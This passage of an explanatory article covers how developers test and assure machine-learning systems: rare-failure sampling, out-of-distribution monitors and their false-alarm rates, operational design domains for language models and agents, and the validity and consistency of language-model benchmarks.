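These miles are good evidence about an average in the places where Waymo drives, which get little or no snow. Teoh and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to new locations or other companies. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, and Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that the industry has no common measure for comparing safety claims. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage but can't show how often any company's cars crash.

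Driverless miles also accumulate only after the decision to remove the driver, so they can't inform it. Waymo bases that decision on a separate safety case, a structured argument that draws on simulation and other tests.

### Finding rare failures with fewer tests

In a simulator, developers can run more tests in difficult conditions. With importance sampling, they make these conditions more common than in real use, then weight each failure to undo the change:

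estimated rate = (1/n) × sum over failures of (probability in real use / probability in testing)

Suppose a driving system fails whenever low sun and a wet road coincide, and each occurs independently in 10% of driving. The true failure rate is 1%. If the developer makes each condition occur independently in 50% of tests, a quarter of the tests fail, and the developer weights each failure by (0.1 / 0.5)² = 0.04. The estimate still averages 1%, but it takes about 33 times fewer tests to reach the same precision.

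This works so well only because the developer knew which two conditions mattered. Suppose the developer instead raises ten conditions from 10% of driving to 50%. A quarter of the tests still fail, but their weights now also depend on eight irrelevant conditions. The weights of the failed tests range from one ten-millionth to 4.4, so a few heavily weighted failures dominate the estimate. The developer would need about twice as many tests as with plain random sampling for an equally precise estimate.

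In practice, researchers have therefore tried to change as few variables as possible. In 2017, Ding Zhao and colleagues at the University of Michigan simulated cars cutting in front of an automated vehicle and described each lane change with three variables. They calculated that 1,000 miles of their tests contained as many challenging situations as 2 to 20 million miles of ordinary driving. Shuo Feng and colleagues (2023) worked with whole traffic scenes, which have far more variables. They trained the surrounding vehicles to behave dangerously only at critical moments and left the rest of the traffic natural. This made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

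Importance sampling can also give a false sense of precision. If a system has two equally common kinds of failure and the chosen tests almost never reach one of them, the estimate will usually be about half the true rate, with a narrow margin of error.

Adaptive methods use earlier results to choose the next test. One of them, subset simulation, reaches a rare failure in stages. For a collision-avoidance system, it would simulate ordinary encounters, keep the 10% in which the aircraft came closest, and create new encounters by varying those. After six stages, the remaining encounters represent a one-in-a-million event. With 1,000 runs per stage this takes 6,000 runs, whereas plain random testing would need 100 million to produce about 100 such events. But the method needs near misses to guide it toward the failure, so it works poorly if a network suddenly gives a wrong advisory in encounters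 that otherwise look safe.

Adaptive stress testing looks for likely failures but doesn't estimate how often they occur. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues applied it in 2015 to a prototype of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. The search chose disturbances, such as changes in the aircraft's movements. Its score was higher when the aircraft came closer together, and also when the disturbances were more likely to occur in practice. The engineers could then examine probable failures instead of bizarre ones.

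Extra parameters make a search more likely to miss a failure region. Suppose a search finds a particular failure only if it starts in the correct half of every parameter's range. A random start then has a one in eight chance of success with three parameters, one in 1,024 with ten, and about one in a million with twenty.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Developers can also accept that some conditions will go untested and add a runtime monitor that flags inputs unlike the training data (out-of-distribution detection).

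One approach is to train a second model to estimate how likely each input is under the distribution of the training data, and flag the unlikely ones. These estimates require a great deal of data and can be badly misleading for images. In 2019, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained several kinds of generative models on the CIFAR-10 photographs and found that the models gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to the training photographs. A monitor that flagged low likelihoods would have accepted the house numbers.

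In many dimensions, the point of highest density can be far from nearly all the data. Suppose an image has 3,072 values, each following an independent bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest where every value is zero, which is a plain grey image, but that image would practically never occur. The squared distances of the values from zero add up, so almost all samples lie about √3,072 ≈ 55 units from the grey image. Nalisnick and colleagues found something similar in their data, because the house-number images vary less than the CIFAR-10 photographs and sit inside the region those photographs spread across.

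A monitor can instead flag inputs whose likelihood is unusually high or low. This catches the grey image, but not an unfamiliar input whose likelihood is typical.

Distance-based monitors, which compare an input's learned representation with those of the training examples, usually do better on images. One version measures the distance to the centre of the nearest class, adjusted for how much the data vary in each direction. Another measures the distance to, say, the 50th nearest training example. Neither has to estimate a density over all the pixels. However, a monitor that uses the tested network's own representation can't detect differences that the representation misses, so it could accept the first crack it receives as a familiar scratch.

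Runtime monitors are worse at detecting unfamiliar images when those images resemble the training data. Version 1.5 of OpenOOD, a benchmark from 2023, tests monitors for classifiers trained on ImageNet. The score is the chance that a monitor rates a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. A simple monitor that uses the classifier's confidence scored about 85% on clearly different images, such as textures, but only 76% on objects similar to the training classes. In 2024, Kai Xu and colleagues raised these scores to about 97% and 81% with a method called SCALE. The scores on similar objects are more relevant to the damage camera, because a new kind of damage would appear on an ordinary panel.

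### When detection is learnable

In 2022, Zhen Fang and colleagues asked whether a monitor can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. They called detection learnable if an algorithm with enough familiar examples gets as close as desired to the best available detector, no matter which unfamiliar inputs from an allowed set arrive later.

They proved that this is impossible in general when familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose a faint mark could be either harmless dirt, which is in the training data, or a new kind of corrosion. Whether the monitor should flag it depends on how often corrosion looks like that. Two airlines could have identical training data but different corrosion. The same algorithm would then produce the same monitor for both, and it couldn't be the best one for each.

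Fang and colleagues proved that if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, a large enough standard neural network can learn to tell them apart when the set of possible inputs is finite, but no such network can when the set is infinite. Digital photographs form a finite set because each pixel has a limited number of values. But there are so many possible photographs that the theorem is little help in deciding how many to collect. Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection can be learned for narrower problems, such as when there are only a few possible distributions of familiar data. Developers therefore have a better chance of success if they can describe the unfamiliar inputs they expect.

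### False alarms at 30 frames a second

A false alarm rate that looks low in a benchmark can be unusable in a moving vehicle. A camera running at 30 frames a second produces 30 × 3,600 = 108,000 frames an hour. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of familiar frames, it raises 1,080 false alarms an hour, or one every 3.3 seconds on average.

Most of the alarms would also be false. Suppose one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar and the monitor catches 95% of these. It would raise about ten correct alarms an hour alongside the 1,080 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct.

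To average one false alarm an hour, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.0009% per frame. Developers can reduce false alarms by requiring several flagged frames in a row. Requiring five would almost eliminate them if errors in successive frames were independent, but a strange reflection may last for a second and affect all 30 frames. If all the falsely flagged frames came in one-second bursts, there would still be 36 false alarms an hour. Raising the threshold reduces them further, but the monitor then misses more unfamiliar inputs.

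The same 1% rate could be acceptable for the damage camera. A technician who takes 2,000 photographs of an aircraft would get about 20 false alarms, which an inspector could check by eye. A car on a busy road has no equally easy response, because braking for every alarm would itself be dangerous.

Developers also can't multiply the error rates of the system and its monitor to get the rate of undetected failures. Suppose the damage camera fails on 1% of photographs and the monitor misses 5% of unfamiliar ones. The rate of undetected failures would be 0.05% only if the monitor caught 95% of the camera's failures, but many failures occur on photographs that look familiar. The monitor is more likely to add protection if it uses different information, such as a second sensor. For VerticalCAS, the monitor can simply check whether each of the five variables is within its planned range.

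## What happens when a model has no fixed domain of use?

The developers of the damage camera can't list every possible photograph, but they know what the camera is for, so they can name lighting, distance and type of damage as ODD parameters. A general-purpose language model has no such task. Suppose its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The number of possible prompts of 100 tokens is then

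(10^5)^100 = 10^500

There are far fewer possible prompts than images the camera could receive, so the number of inputs alone isn't the new difficulty. Most of these prompts are meaningless strings. The meaningful ones include requests for a poem, a tax calculation and a diagnosis, and nobody has listed the parameters that distinguish them from the meaningless ones or sort them into bins.

Mock and colleagues, at Fraunhofer IAIS, consider it practically impossible to write an operational design domain (ODD) for a foundation model, a model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. A case for trustworthiness combines many separate results about a defined task, and no collection of results could show that a model "can do everything". The acceptable error rate also depends on the use, and is lower when software for detecting people stops a driverless train than when the same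 software switches on a porch light.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which deals with policing, argues that open-ended outputs have no settled standard of correctness. This is often true, as with a summary of a witness statement, but it is too strong for requests such as adding up a column of figures.

### What an ODD for language could contain

Developers can write an ODD for a small enough task. Mock and colleagues give the example of a language model that reads about someone flipping a coin and works out which side is up. The ODD allows at most two flips. If the number of flips is the only parameter, three tests would cover the ODD completely, with zero, one and two flips. But the texts could also differ in wording, names, order and language, and Mock and colleagues report that foundation models are very sensitive to a prompt's phrasing. Wording would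 therefore have to be a parameter too, and it has no obvious bins.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes a much broader operational design domain (ODD) with five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system where harm could start, protected characteristics such as race, and assets such as data or money. Assessors go through combinations of these and write down what could go wrong. For example, a skin cancer classifier might miss tumours on darker skin because its training data included too few examples of darker skin.

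This is a sensible way to look for hazards, but the categories are too coarse for measuring test coverage. "Human health" is one of 17 applications and would include a question about sunburn as well as one about a chemotherapy dose. The proposal also calls for a separate risk assessment for each intended use. It compares this to aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design and have no procedure for "generic" vehicles.

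### Agents choose some of their own inputs

An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a command line. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes the usual loop. The software gives the model the user's request, descriptions of the tools and any relevant memory, such as the user's location. When the model requests a tool, the software runs it and adds the result to the messages. The model then reads all the messages before choosing its next step. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or when it reaches a step limit.

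An agent's input at step ten depends on the nine earlier steps and on the contents of the websites and files it used. With ten tools and 20 steps, there are 10^20 possible sequences of tools, not counting the different things the agent can ask each tool to do. If the agent has memory, the same request can also lead to different actions for two users.

Small error rates also add up over long tasks. If errors were independent, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right would complete 82% of 20-step tasks without an error, and 37% of 100-step tasks. Agents can notice and correct their mistakes, so they may do much better. But an early false result can also mislead the agent at every later step.

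### Narrowing the application

Mock and colleagues recommend assessing the finished application instead of the foundation model. Developers first define the task and the permitted inputs, then analyse the risks and set measurable targets. They can use public benchmarks to choose a model, but they need their own data to test the application, because a model that summarises news articles well may still leave out the important parts when summarising a legal contract.

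EASA has left generative AI out of its current rulemaking proposal, but in medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared UpDoc, an app that uses a language model to help patients manage their insulin, on 23 December 2025. Patients report their blood glucose by voice or text, and the app tells them how much insulin to take. According to the *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* (FDA, 2025), the app is available only on prescription, to adults with type 2 diabetes. A clinician sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rule for adjusting doses. The language model handles the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose, according to *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* by the law firm Steptoe.

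This design lets developers test the dose calculation, the most dangerous part of the app, with ordinary methods, because the dose depends on a few readings and the clinician's settings. The FDA also agreed in advance to six categories of later changes, such as new languages and new ways to enter data. Any change must leave the dosing logic deterministic, and readings imported from other sources must exactly match manually entered ones.

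The conversation is harder to test. If a patient says "two hundred and ten" and the app records 110, even an algorithm that works correctly will base the dose on 110. In its summary, FDA describes studies in which patients and clinicians carried out the critical tasks safely, but it gives no error rate for the conversation. It lists clinical studies as "not applicable" and doesn't mention language models.

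McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that UpDoc called its app the first cleared medical software with patient-facing language models. But a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI. Both statements can be true if FDA regards UpDoc as a dose calculator with a conversational interface. The case is therefore weak evidence that a regulator can assess a language model, and better evidence that developers can keep the model out of the most important decision.

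FDA is also considering devices that give the model more freedom. In August 2026 it asked for comments on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is not official guidance. MedTech Dive reports that FDA thinks the range of inputs and outputs may be too large to test, and is considering a "competency-based assessment" inspired by doctors' exams and supervised practice. According to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for thorough monitoring afterwards.

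Defining a narrow task for a model doesn't limit what people type into it. Mock and colleagues give the example of someone sending a cake recipe to a chatbot for fixing internet connections. Developers can filter out such messages, but the filter will make errors of its own.

Restricting what the system can do is often easier than testing its behavior. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) contrasts general-purpose agents, which have broad tools such as a command line, with domain-specific agents, which have only the tools their task requires. If an airline's assistant can look up bookings but has no access to the payment system, no prompt can make it issue a refund. The airline can know this without testing any of the 10^500 prompts. The assistant could still wrongly promise a refund, so the airline would have to test what it tells customers.

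### Sampling real use

A company that already runs a language model can grade its answers to a random sample of real requests without first listing the conditions of use. By the rule of three, finding no serious errors in 3,000 answers would put the serious error rate below 0.1% with about 95% confidence. A service that handles a million requests a day could still make up to 1,000 serious errors a day within that limit.

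The company can also sort requests by type and weight each type's error rate by how often that type occurs. Engineers call these frequencies an operational profile. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) develops such a method but, without real usage data, simulates the profile from four benchmarks.

The profile can change as soon as a better model comes out. Suppose a new release halves every error rate, and people respond by asking it more tax questions:

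| Type of request | Old error rate | Old share of use | New error rate | New share of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting emails | 1% | 70% | 0.5% | 50% |
| Summarising documents | 3% | 25% | 1.5% | 25% |
| Tax questions | 20% | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| All requests | 2.45% | 100% | 3.1% | 100% |

A new model can be better than the old one at every task and still have a higher overall error rate, because people start giving it harder tasks. Developers couldn't have predicted this from the old model's logs, which contain only what people thought was worth asking that model.

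Before the release, the company could run the logged requests through the new model, which works for single questions. But in a longer conversation, the user's second message responds to the old model's first answer, so the rest of the log may make no sense once the new model answers differently. Agents have the same problem, because the logged tool results come from the old model's tool calls. The company would get better evidence by releasing the new model to a small share of users first and grading a fresh sample.

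Logs also don't contain the right answers. Users may complain about an error they notice, but someone who gets bad tax advice might not find out for a year. And a developer who builds on another company's model may not know that the company has released a new version. According to Covington, FDA asks how device makers could detect such updates, for example through contracts or technical controls.

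### Benchmarks as samples

Before a release, developers rely heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, treat the tasks in a benchmark as a sample from a much larger set that could measure the same ability. With 29 expert reviewers, they examined 445 language model benchmarks from major conferences between 2018 and 2024:

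| What the benchmark papers do | Share |
|---|---|
| Define the ability they want to measure | 78.2% |
| Use a contested definition (among those that give one) | 47.8% |
| Choose at least some tasks at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| Take all their tasks from readily accessible datasets | 12.3% |
| Use complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Compare results using uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
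| Offer evidence that the benchmark measures what it should | 53.4% |

These shares are approximate. Agreement between two reviewers of the same paper averaged 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But even if the shares were off by a lot, random selection would still be in the minority.

Without a defined set of tasks, a margin of error has little meaning. If a model gets 90% of 500 randomly drawn questions right, the margin is about 2.6 percentage points, but it applies only to the pool those questions were drawn from. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its question writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle larger numbers.

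Comparing several benchmarks can help show whether they measure the same ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that if several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should agree more with one another than with scores for other abilities. Agreement is weaker evidence when benchmarks share material, and Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% reuse data from earlier ones. Agreement also doesn't show that the benchmarks measure the ability a particular user needs.

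### Right once or right every time

A single score can also hide inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam. The tasks form 136 families of four, and those in a family require the same skill but differ in details such as names, word order or layout. At least three out of four people solved the original task in every family.

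Each model tried each task six times. The strictest measure is the chance that four tries, drawn at random from the six, are all correct on all four tasks, which takes 16 correct answers. If a model gets a task right c times out of six, the chance for that task is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four tries from c. The chance is 1 for six correct tries and 5/15, or one third, for five. The family's score is the product for its four tasks, so one wrong answer out of 24 lowers it from 100% to 33%.

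| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged 86% on the strict measure. Some drop is expected, since a model with independent errors on 2% of tries would get 16 in a row right only 72% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra does better than 72% because it tends to fail the same few tasks every time. Giving it four tries at each task raises its score by only 0.1 points. A tester can easily reproduce such errors, but only if the test includes one of those tasks.

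The results within families make coverage hard to measure. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any errors had them on just one of the four versions. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version. Models answered that version wrong in 78 of 108 tries, compared with 11 of 324 for the other three versions combined. If a developer treated this family as one cell of an ODD and tested a single version, the result would depend mostly on which version the developer picked.

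People's sense of difficulty is a poor guide to which tasks to test. Models did worst on visual tasks, which people found easiest, and mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. This weakens the comparison with medical exams. An examiner can usually assume that a doctor who answers hard questions can also count the tablets in a photograph, but a language model that answers the same questions may miscount them.

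Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of several earlier models had failed, so the exam doesn't measure how often models fail in everyday use. It also doesn't show that models are less consistent than people. Individual people got 90.8% of the original tasks right on a single try. If their errors were independent, they would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time, but nobody tested them that way.

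### Do more capable models make this easier?

Broad training should leave fewer inputs entirely new to the model. A classifier trained only on dents has no examples of cracks, but a general model's training data probably includes pictures and descriptions of both. Newer models also make fewer errors. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, the single-try error rate on Humanity's First Exam fell from 14.3% to 6.6%, and the strict score rose from 49.7% to 73.7%.

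Familiarity can also cause errors. In 8% of the wrong answers in the exam, the model gave the solution to a well-known version of a puzzle and missed the detail that had changed, or accepted a false premise. More reasoning helps with some tasks much more than others. When Gemini 4 Carbon used more reasoning, its strict score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual tasks.

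People also give better models more work. Mock and colleagues expect applications built on powerful foundation models to take on more complex and responsible tasks, which then need more protection. Even if the improvement from Fable 5.1 to 5.2 carried over to everyday use, total errors would still rise if people used the model more than about 2.2 times as much. Each error could also do more harm if people used the model for tax returns rather than birthday poems.

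As errors become rarer, developers need larger samples to measure them, and users may stop checking the answers. Mock and colleagues warn that the confident tone of language models already encourages blind trust.

A more capable model is mostly an improvement for an application with a fixed task, and developers can rerun the same tests to see whether it fails less often. For a general assistant, the error rate on each familiar task may fall while people start using it for tasks that nobody has tested. Greater capability helps much more with errors on familiar tasks than with untested uses, because developers still don't know everything people will ask the model to do.
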